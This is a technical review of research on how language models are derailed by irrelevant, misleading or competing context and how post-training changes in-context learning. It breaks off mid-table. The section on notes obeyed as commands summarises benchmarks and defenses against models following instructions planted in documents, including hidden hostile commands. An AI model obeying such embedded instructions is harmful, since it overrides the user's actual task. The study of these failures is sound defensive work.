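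They found the intrusion heads by giving every head $h$ a score:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)}\,\max\left(0,\; g_h^{(i,\text{alone})} - g_h^{(i,\text{with})}\right)$$

Here $a_h^{(i)}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text in example $i$, and $g_h$ is the amount the head adds directly to the right answer's logit, measured once with the question alone and once with the irrelevant text included. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the irrelevant text and adds 0.2 less to the logit for "Berlin" when that text is present, its score on that example is 0.06.

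"Berlin" loses support because these heads contribute less from the question itself. What they take from the unrelated sentence promotes words about computers and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Much of the loss in support also appeared when the researchers used neutral filler of the same length.

### Masking the intrusion heads

The remedy is to stop about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the surrounding text when the model computes its next token. The attention they would have spent there goes to the rest of the prompt. If $P_h$ is what a head takes from the blocked text, $U_h$ is what it takes from everything else, and $a_h$ is the blocked share of its attention, the mask changes the head's output by

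$$-P_h + \frac{a_h}{1-a_h}\,U_h$$

For a head that had given the blocked text 20% of its attention, the mask removes that part and makes the rest 25% stronger.

Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using simple factual questions, then used the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems, questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages, and medical questions about a research abstract. They measured the share of lost accuracy that the mask restored. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% of the Wikipedia questions correctly with only the useful passages, 18% with eight irrelevant passages added, and 47% with the added passages and the mask. The mask restored 29 of the 50 lost points, or 58%.

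The average over the four tasks was 57%, including 63% for the medical questions. A second table in the paper gives 45% for the medical questions, counting only conditions with results for every method. Using that figure lowers the average to 52%. With four irrelevant passages instead of eight, the mask did not help Llama on the Wikipedia questions. Masking the twenty highest-scoring heads restored only about 30%, probably because some of those heads also attend to useful text.

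The Germany example may not explain these gains. On factual questions of that kind, a short unrelated text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. The mask seems to have a much larger effect in long prompts full of passages than in the simple case the researchers used to work out the mechanism.

All the accuracy results for the mask come from base models, so nobody has yet shown that it makes a tuned model more accurate. The only tuned model in the study is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which received the same raw text as its base version. Heads in the two versions ranked in nearly the same order by intrusion score, and 13 of the top 20 were the same, so tuning seems to have preserved much of this mechanism. But masking ten heads in the tuned model changed the right answer's logit by only +0.006 with short irrelevant text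 and −0.017 with long text.

### The same questions before and after tuning

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) directly compare base and tuned models in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put long strings of made-up words before ordinary test questions. The strings contain no facts or instructions, so they should not change the answers.

Average accuracy can hide the effect, because filler may turn some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. The researchers therefore calculated the change $\Delta_i$ in the chance of a correct answer for each question $i$, and averaged its size:

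$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

They also reported the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 40% on ten and rises from 40% to 90% on ten others. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10 points and the average drop among the worst 10% is 50 points.

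The next table compares two base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the scores are based on the probability each model gave to the correct option.

| Model | Score without filler | Change in score | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, tuned | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
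| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, tuned | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Tuning increased instability in both models. In the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, imitation training raised instability substantially with only a modest change in the score, and preference training then raised both.

Part of the increase may come from overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one answer letter. Switching letters therefore changes their scores more. Tuned Gemma also had more correct answers to lose. Even so, these results provide no evidence that tuning makes a model better at ignoring meaningless text.

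Larger commercial models have stable average accuracy, but their worst tenth can drop much more. Across four tests, 10,000 tokens of made-up words changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points, while its worst tenth dropped by 4 to 12 points. On the difficult test MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 2.1 points, but its worst tenth dropped by 26. For Mistral Large 3 on the science test GPQA, the worst tenth dropped by 53 points. Zhang and colleagues ran these models with reasoning switched off. When they asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the drop in its worst tenth on MMLU-Pro shrank from 20 points to 6.

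The affected questions differed between models, so a developer can't just remove the fragile ones from a test. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted whether filler would change its answer, but not whether the change would help.

Distraction can also cause confabulation. When filler made GPT-5.4 worse at SimpleQA questions, 96% of the new errors were false facts. Nearly any wrong answer on that test is a false fact, but the model had often answered the same questions correctly without the filler.

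### Arithmetic with many distractors

Made-up words are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues built a harder arithmetic test, GSM-DC, in which the distractors look just like the useful information. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others (for instance, one campus has one more supermarket than another), and the distractors are extra quantities of the same kind that the solution does not need.

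The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems that needed five steps, Grok 3 Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The distractors affected the final answers less than the steps leading to them, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed some of the damage.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 worked solutions, either without distractors or with many. The table shows how often the two versions got every step right on problems of up to 15 steps.

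| Training problems | Test without distractors | Test with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

The two versions look equally good on clean problems, and only the second column shows that one of them can't handle extra information. Training on problems with distractors largely removed this failure here, using imitation alone. But the training and test problems used the same sentence templates, and on longer problems with distractors the better version still solved only 19%, compared with 13% for the other.

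### Misleading passages in realistic tasks

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned reasoning models on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven datasets covering questions about supplied documents, difficult reasoning, aspects of model behavior such as social bias, and tool use in customer service. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a misleading passage. A language model wrote the misleading passages to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers removed any distractor that did help.

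| Model | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Each figure is the harmonic mean of eleven scores (11 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which gives low scores a lot of weight. The last model's average fell by 81% with misleading passages, the largest drop in the study, but much of that drop comes from a single score of 0.8 on one of the customer service tests. With an ordinary average, it would fall from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0. These losses are still large, and they show that heavy post-training had not made the models robust.

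Misleading passages hurt Gemini most on a few kinds of task. Its score fell from 84 to 33 on one set of questions about supplied documents and from 75 to 25 on retail customer service, but only from 88 to 83 on the mathematics competition AIME. A misleading passage probably does more harm when the task requires the model to rely on supplied text, because the passage then looks like evidence.

Lee and colleagues also write that random text alone can make models misaligned, but the bias test they cite gives little support for this. With random documents, Gemini's score fell from 94.0 to 90 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 87. Their table lists the scores they cite, 60.5 for Gemini and 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, under misleading passages.

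More reasoning did not reliably help. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Letting a model use tools and work in several steps improved its results on clean questions but worsened them when there were distractors, partly because the model could be misled by its own earlier output. By contrast, reasoning made GPT-4.1 more stable when the irrelevant text was made-up words. Reasoning gives a model a chance to discard meaningless text, but also more opportunities to use a plausible distractor.

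### Four remedies on one small model

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3 4B, which had already been post-trained. The first was a prompt designed to help the model find relevant material in a large body of text. The second was imitation training on NoisyInstruct, a new dataset that pairs questions and answers with distractors and sometimes with useful hints.

The other two remedies used reinforcement learning on the same dataset. The first rewarded only a correct final answer. Another language model judged the answers because many were free text, which made this a looser form of outcome training than running a program's tests. The second added what the researchers call a rationale-aware reward, given for using the right source. The model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning, and the judge compared that part with the correct reference.

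| Remedy for Qwen3 4B | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Imitation training | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Outcome reward | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Outcome and source reward | 44.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The harmonic mean of the eleven scores for the best method with random documents is 44.7, not the 55.5 printed in the paper, so the method's gain over no remedy is 25%, not 55%.

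Even the corrected figure depends heavily on one dataset. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, the model trained with both the outcome and source rewards scored 33.4, and the model trained with only the outcome reward scored 15.9. If both had scored 15.9 on that set, the average with both rewards would be 39.4, which is 1.3 points above the average with the outcome reward alone. In the other two conditions, the source reward added 1.6 and 1.9 points. Most of the reliable improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding the right source added a little more.

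Imitation training made the model much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing abilities. The scores fit that explanation, since the model declined even on tasks where distractors had done little harm to other models. It may have become less capable rather than more distractible. Imitation plausibly succeeded in GSM-DC because a small model was trained and tested on the same narrow task, whereas NoisyInstruct had to improve an already tuned model on eleven varied datasets.

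The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B gained less from the combined rewards. Its averages rose from 45.5 to 47.6 with random documents, from 49.4 to 50.5 with unrelated chats and from 41.6 to 44.4 with misleading passages. Imitation training again lowered all three by about 30%. These results support outcome training over imitation as a general remedy, but the gains are too small to show that outcome training removes the failure.

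### Notes that a model obeys as commands

Tuning could also create a new kind of distraction, because it teaches a model to follow instructions, and documents often contain text that looks like instructions. If a user asks for a translation of a report that contains the editor's note "output as JSON", the model should translate the note with the rest of the report, but it may reply in JSON.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each item has one real task, such as translating or summarising a text, and a document containing three harmless notes of this kind. The task may come in the same message as the document, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. To pass, a model must do the task in the right format without obeying any of the three notes. GPT-4o judged the answers, and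 the researchers checked samples of its judgments by hand.

In the Qwen3 family, bigger models did worse. With reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Reasoning lowered the scores of the smaller models, up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. Because these three include the largest models, either the design or the size could explain the benefit.

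To look for a cause, Su and colleagues compared how natural each model found a correct answer and a distracted one. They used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The smallest model's perplexity was 2.24 times as high for distracted answers as for correct ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model the ratio was only 1.30, so answers that obeyed the notes were almost as predictable to it as answers that ignored them. However, the distracted answers all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, while the correct ones came from Gemini 3 Pro. The lower ratio may only reflect that larger Qwen3 models are better at predicting the 235-billion-parameter model's wording.

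Su and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that imitation training narrowed the gap between correct and distracted answers. Their experiment compares tuned models of different sizes, not base models with their tuned versions, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the problem. A larger model might also be better at detecting a faint hint in a document, which is useful when the hint comes from the user.

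Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 2,000 new items and rewarded it for the share of the five scoring criteria it met.

| Where the task appears | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the document | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The improvement carried over to the other two arrangements, even though all the training items had the task and the document in one message. Scores on general tests of instruction following rose slightly, so the model had not just become less obedient. But the training and test items came from the same process, and real documents may contain other kinds of notes.

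The training also casts doubt on the idea that the perplexity ratio is the main thing that determines how often a model obeys a stray note. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, but the model's average pass rate rose from 59.1% to 69.3%. The smallest model had a lower pass rate than that, even though its ratio was 2.24.

A more direct solution is to mark which text is an instruction. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained two base models to carry out only the instructions identified by special markers. When tested with hostile commands hidden in ordinary text, the models obeyed at most 0.1% of them, compared with 96% to 100% after ordinary chat tuning. The larger model lost an average of 1.4 points in general ability. Harmless notes should be no harder to ignore, but the researchers mainly tested deliberate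 attacks.

### Length and competing content

Models often do worse as prompts get longer, but longer prompts also tend to contain more distractors. To separate the two effects, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) kept the length fixed and changed only the content.

The task was to find one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and repeat the code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text, such as random words, or more statements in the same form. In Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% with similar statements.

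Liu explains this by how attention works. If the useful statement has an attention score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the share of attention that the useful statement keeps is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the useful statement's score $s^*$ is 5. With a thousand filler tokens scoring −5, it still gets 96% of the attention, but with just one competing token scoring 5, it gets half. In five models, the statement's measured share of attention, $a^*$, accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the right answer's probability fell, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

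The experiment is better evidence about contradictions than about distractors. Some of the added statements gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the prompt told the model which code was right. With one such rival, even a perfect reader could do no better than split its probability between the two codes. Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse. At about 2,000 tokens, one rival cut the probability of the right code to roughly a quarter, and two cut it to about a tenth. But in prompts with similar statements and no contradiction, all five models were 97% to 100% accurate, so text that merely looked like the evidence did almost no harm in this task, at least at lengths of up to 2,000 tokens.

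Liu also questions earlier evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but kept the useful text as far apart as before, and accuracy still dropped. When Liu did this with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B found the code only about half the time, although it found it almost every time when the same filler was visible. Hiding the text leaves long gaps that did not occur in the model's training, so the drop does not fairly measure the effect of length. Still, length may matter more in other tasks. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's MMLU score from 59% to 36%, while neutral text lowered it to 57.5%.

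These are small models and the task is simple retrieval. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested four much stronger tuned models. One benchmark, BABILong, scatters facts about the locations of people and objects through prose from books, and the model must find and combine up to three of them to answer a question. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length in two ways, either by removing the middle regardless of its contents or by removing only the filler.

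| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 95% |

Removing the middle lowered scores sharply because it usually removed some of the facts as well. Removing only the filler raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 10 points and made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. Neutral text can therefore reduce accuracy when a model has to combine facts, even if it does no harm when the model only has to find one. Filler of this kind no longer seems to be a problem for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at up to 32,000 tokens. Opus still answered about 27% of the questions wrongly with most of the filler gone, so its remaining errors must have some other cause.

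On a second test, in which models trace connections through a long list, removing irrelevant entries also made no significant difference to any of the four models' scores. On a third test, which asks for a particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after Arjmandi removed turns that should not have mattered, even though the requested reply was still in the prompt.

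## Learning from examples in the prompt before and after fine-tuning

Weak in-context learning is the opposite of distraction. The prompt contains something that should change the answer, but the model responds much as it would have without it.

The effect of tuning depends on what the examples are for. Some examples draw on an ability the model already has. A prompt might show three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence. The model learned French in pretraining, so the examples only have to indicate the task, and a tuned model often needs just an instruction instead. Other examples must override the model's expectations. If a user pastes in five old emails and asks for a sixth in the same style, the model has to set aside its usual style and infer the user's from the samples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found that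 post-training affects these two uses very differently. They call the first capability elicitation and the second in-context steerability.

Predicting one person's survey answers is an example of the second kind. Suppose a survey asks whether people trust the police, the press, the courts and other institutions, and suppose there are only two types of respondent. Trusting people make up 70% of the population and answer "yes" to each question with probability 0.9. Distrustful people make up 30% and answer "yes" with probability 0.2. For a person whose other answers are unknown, the best estimate of a "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Earlier answers change the estimate through Bayes' rule:

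$$p(y_k \mid y_{<k}) = \sum_{c} p(y_k \mid c)\,p(c \mid y_{<k}), \qquad p(c \mid y_{<k}) \propto p(c)\prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the type of respondent and $y_j$ is the answer to question $j$. After one "no", the chance that the next answer is "yes" falls to 36%, and after three to about 20%. A model that initially assigns only a 1 in 10,000 chance to the respondent being distrustful would still put the chance of a "yes" at 87% after the same three answers.

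### Measuring how well models adapt to examples

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many involve predicting one person's opinions, ratings or preferences. Others consist of random draws from an unknown distribution, or interchangeable texts such as poems in a particular format. The researchers tested the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

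Each prompt contains a description $d$ of the task, followed by a series of examples with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, such as one respondent's survey questions and answers. The model predicts every output from the description and the examples before it, and its loss on output $k$ is

$$\ell_k = -\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid d, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

For tasks with a short list of possible outputs, the researchers also measured accuracy, meaning how often the model's greedy answer matched the real one. They averaged both measures over every position in the series, from the first few examples to as many as fit into 1,024 tokens. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model, two of them in chat style, and kept the best result, so a poor format is unlikely to explain the tuned models' scores.

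Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what tuned models are trained to do. In the same procedure on eight tests of ordinary abilities, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 2 and made no significant difference in 13. The published counts omit one comparison from each set. Tuned models can therefore still use examples to identify a familiar task, but they are worse at using them to revise the predictions they would otherwise make.

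The losses show more damage. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, the tuned version had a higher loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it was higher in 11 of 25 comparisons and lower in 3. On free-text tasks, the loss was higher in 117 of 144 comparisons across the three families and lower in 2.

The table gives results for two tasks. In the first, the model predicts one person's answers to the World Values Survey. In the second, it predicts one person's judgments about which numbers belong to a set. "Spectrum" is the researchers' own tuning method.

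| Task and model | Loss: base | Loss: tuned | Loss: Spectrum | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Survey, Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Survey, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Numbers, Gemma 3 12B | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 64.3% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
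| Numbers, Qwen3 14B | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| Numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

On the survey, tuned Gemma predicted the person's answer correctly almost as often as its base version. But its loss of 4.10 means it typically gave that answer a probability of less than 2%, compared with about 22% for the base model. It put nearly all its probability on one option and was badly wrong when the person chose another. Its calibration error on this task was 0.223, compared with 0.015 for the base model.

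On the five multiple-choice tasks that the researchers kept for final testing, the base and tuned versions have almost the same average accuracy, about 43%, so much of the damage on these tasks is overconfidence, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found on knowledge questions. Overconfidence matters a lot to someone who wants to simulate a population or know how sure a prediction is, and less to someone who only needs the best guess. The damage also depends on how a developer tunes the model, since tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five tasks.

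### Three possible causes and a remedy

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which could act together. Tuning may give a model expectations so strong that a few examples can't shift them, as with the model that was nearly certain everyone is trusting. It may also train the model too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or fit it too closely to particular benchmarks. They left testing these ideas to future work. The high losses are consistent with the first cause, though tuned models aren't always slow to update. In Laubrock's study, tuned models shifted their preferences further than probability theory prescribes when the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI.

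Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on the kind of series used in the test:

1. Choose a task, such as one person's survey answers, and put its examples in random order.
2. Write the task description, then each input and output, with an end marker after every output. Leave out the description one time in five.
3. Compute the usual next-token loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output as well, because nothing in the prompt would help the model predict it.
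4. Update the weights, and stop after one pass through the data.

The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It does best on later outputs by adjusting to the examples. Ordinary imitation training usually provides one answer per prompt, which gives the model little practice at either. The single pass matters because a model trained repeatedly on the same outputs can memorise them and become overconfident.

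The researchers trained on about 39,000 series and tested on tasks from separate data sources. Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss below the base model's in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved much less. It matched the base model's in 10 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. On free text, the loss matched the base model's in 28 comparisons, was lower in 4 and higher in 1. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly avoids the damage that ordinary tuning does, but it doesn't make the model much better at adapting than it was after pretraining.

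Its gain over the base model is larger when the prompt contains no examples. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the researchers generated 100 answers per prompt and counted the distinct valid ones.

| Version, average of three models | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

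Base models need examples in the prompt to produce valid answers. Tuned models can produce valid answers without examples, but they keep repeating the same few answers, and examples help them much less than they help base models.

Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been through ordinary tuning. With average multiple-choice loss scaled so that the standard Spectrum models score 1.00, these retrained models scored 1.08, compared with 2.62 for ordinary tuned models and 1.19 for base models. Ordinary tuning had therefore mostly hidden the ability to adapt, since a fairly short period of training restored it.

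In the second, they trained base models on series of ordinary ability tasks, which have single right answers. The loss was 1.03, the same as after training on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. Training on tasks with single right answers is therefore not enough to cause the damage, at least in a short run where the model sees many examples per prompt.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning perform about as well as base models on standard tests and generally worse than models given ordinary post-training. They often fail to meet exact requirements, such as answering in five words. A developer who wants both an assistant and a good predictor of individual people may therefore need two models.

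### Training a model towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the training themselves and tested the models at checkpoints to find out when the loss of steering occurs and which part of the training causes it. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show either. The study's prompts state a principle instead of giving examples, which is a simpler form of steering.

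The questions come from CDEval, a set of everyday decisions about cultural values. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a scale such as collectivism to individualism. For each of six scales, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which gave twelve runs per model. They used imitation training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama. They left questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

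At every checkpoint they measured the model's default choice and its steerability. To test steerability, they used prompts that describe one side of a question as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and tell the model to decide by that principle even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both sides when asked, so a model that gives the same answer whichever side the prompt describes scores zero.

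With imitation training, the models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Prompts could easily steer them towards either side at first, but the models became less steerable as training went on, including on topics kept out of training. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side whichever one the prompt asked for. With preference training and reinforcement learning, steerability fell further when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

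GPT-4.1 mini was already a tuned assistant before the experiment, so ordinary post-training had not removed its ability to follow a stated principle. The damage came from a training signal that always pushed in the same direction. Real post-training mixes many goals, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their setup describes commercial models.

### Failing to recognise and refusing to comply

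When a model ignores a request to take the other side, Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure if the model is unable to tell which answer fits that side, and a "won't" failure if it can tell but still doesn't give that answer. To separate the two, they showed the model the same question and description of a principle, but asked which answer expresses the principle instead of asking for a decision. The failure is a "won't" if the model identifies the right answer for both sides but doesn't give both when asked to decide, and a "can't" if it fails both tests.

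Most failures were of the "can't" type. Recognition often declined at nearly the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition failed. The researchers then took the final Llama checkpoints, which scored near zero on both, and trained them only to recognise which answer matched which principle. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

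The word "can't" may overstate what the models had lost. A model with a strong habit of picking the trained answer will also pick it in the recognition test, and will fail even if it still represents both sides. The quick recovery suggests such a habit. So does the finding that some checkpoints could still argue for the opposing answer in their own words when they no longer chose it from the two options, although this ability also declined with more training. Dierking and colleagues add that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over directly to the other. They do not conclude that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steering. The recovery is useful to developers because it shows that a model can regain its flexibility without losing its default.

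They also propose a way to stop the default from becoming so one-sided. The developer sets a target $q$ for how often each perspective should appear in the answers, and reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers, $\mu$ is the weight of the new penalty, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If training without the new penalty would produce a mix $p_0$ on some prompt, the best mix with the penalty is proportional to $p_0^{1-\alpha} q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = \mu/(\beta+\mu)$. For example, if ordinary training would give one side 99% of the answers and the target is an even split, that side gets about 91% when the two penalties have equal weights. In preliminary tests in two settings, the mix moved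 towards its target while training raised the reward on a different value scale. The researchers have not yet established whether this also preserves steerability.

### Learning new rules from long documents

Both studies deal mostly with opinions, preferences and values, so their results may not carry over to work tasks. An employee's request usually has an answer that someone can check, and a manual or policy states the rules outright, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a person's past choices. Becoming too sure of one answer does less harm when only one answer is right. But work tasks also require the model to override what it learned in training, for instance when a company's procedure differs from the usual one.

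*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents. Experts wrote the documents to contain material that models could not have learned in pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or altered versions of real specifications. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria. Another language model checks each answer against them, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one.

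One document is a programming manual for delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous material in gusty wind and demands a function that skips the safety checks. The manual contains no such function, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one. It offered a safe plan instead, but the plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

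The original study tested ten reasoning models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Every model ignored something in the document in more than half of its failed answers and misapplied something in at least 60% of them. Many answers had both faults. Scores were about 6 points lower when a model had to work out a law from data or operate in a simulated environment than when the document stated the rules. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

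The documents nearly always contain what the model needs. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified about 17,500 requirements that the benchmark checks and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its document, mostly to explicit statements. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use long prompts and found only limited gains over giving the model the whole document and asking the question.

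### Requirements that the request does not repeat

A companion benchmark, CL-bench Life, replaces professional documents with group chats, activity logs and personal notes. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6 Luna on the benchmark's 405 tasks. Answering directly, the models solved 14.6% of them on average.

In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation. Notation is the normal way to discuss chess moves, so the models seem to have failed to override an expectation, although they may also have lost track of the user's remark.

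Such omissions are common. Qi and colleagues called a criterion implicit if less than 60% of its main words appeared in the final request. The models met 81% of the explicit criteria but only 67% of the implicit ones, which make up over four-fifths of the total. Overall, they met roughly 70% of the criteria but fully solved about one task in seven. A low score on these benchmarks usually means an incomplete answer, which may be useful or dangerous depending on what is missing.

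Their remedy requires no training. The model first answers questions about what its response must deliver and what it needs to find in the conversation, then writes a draft. It then answers the same questions again with quotations, which a program checks against the conversation, and repairs any faults. This raised the average share of solved tasks to 21.0%, compared with 18.2% for the best of three existing methods. On GPT-6 Luna, a fixed set of instructions, such as to include every item that qualifies, added 3.8 points to the share of criteria met. The questions written for each request added 1.6 points, and the later checking added less than one. Much of the original failure therefore occurred because the model did not look for requirements that it could meet once it found them.

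### Training models to rely on the document

Published documents make poor training material for this skill because a model may already know what they contain. For *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) therefore had a language model rewrite about 3,500 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game manuals, with new names and numbers. The same model wrote questions about each document, and a teacher model answered every question twice, with and without the document. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points.

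They used the resulting 9,625 examples to train Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an already tuned model. In imitation training, it learned from the teacher's reasoning and answers. In reinforcement learning, its reward was the share of criteria it met, as judged by another model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
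| Qwen3.8-2.4T (the teacher) | 23.9 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, before training | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| With reinforcement learning only | 16.9 | 9.1 |
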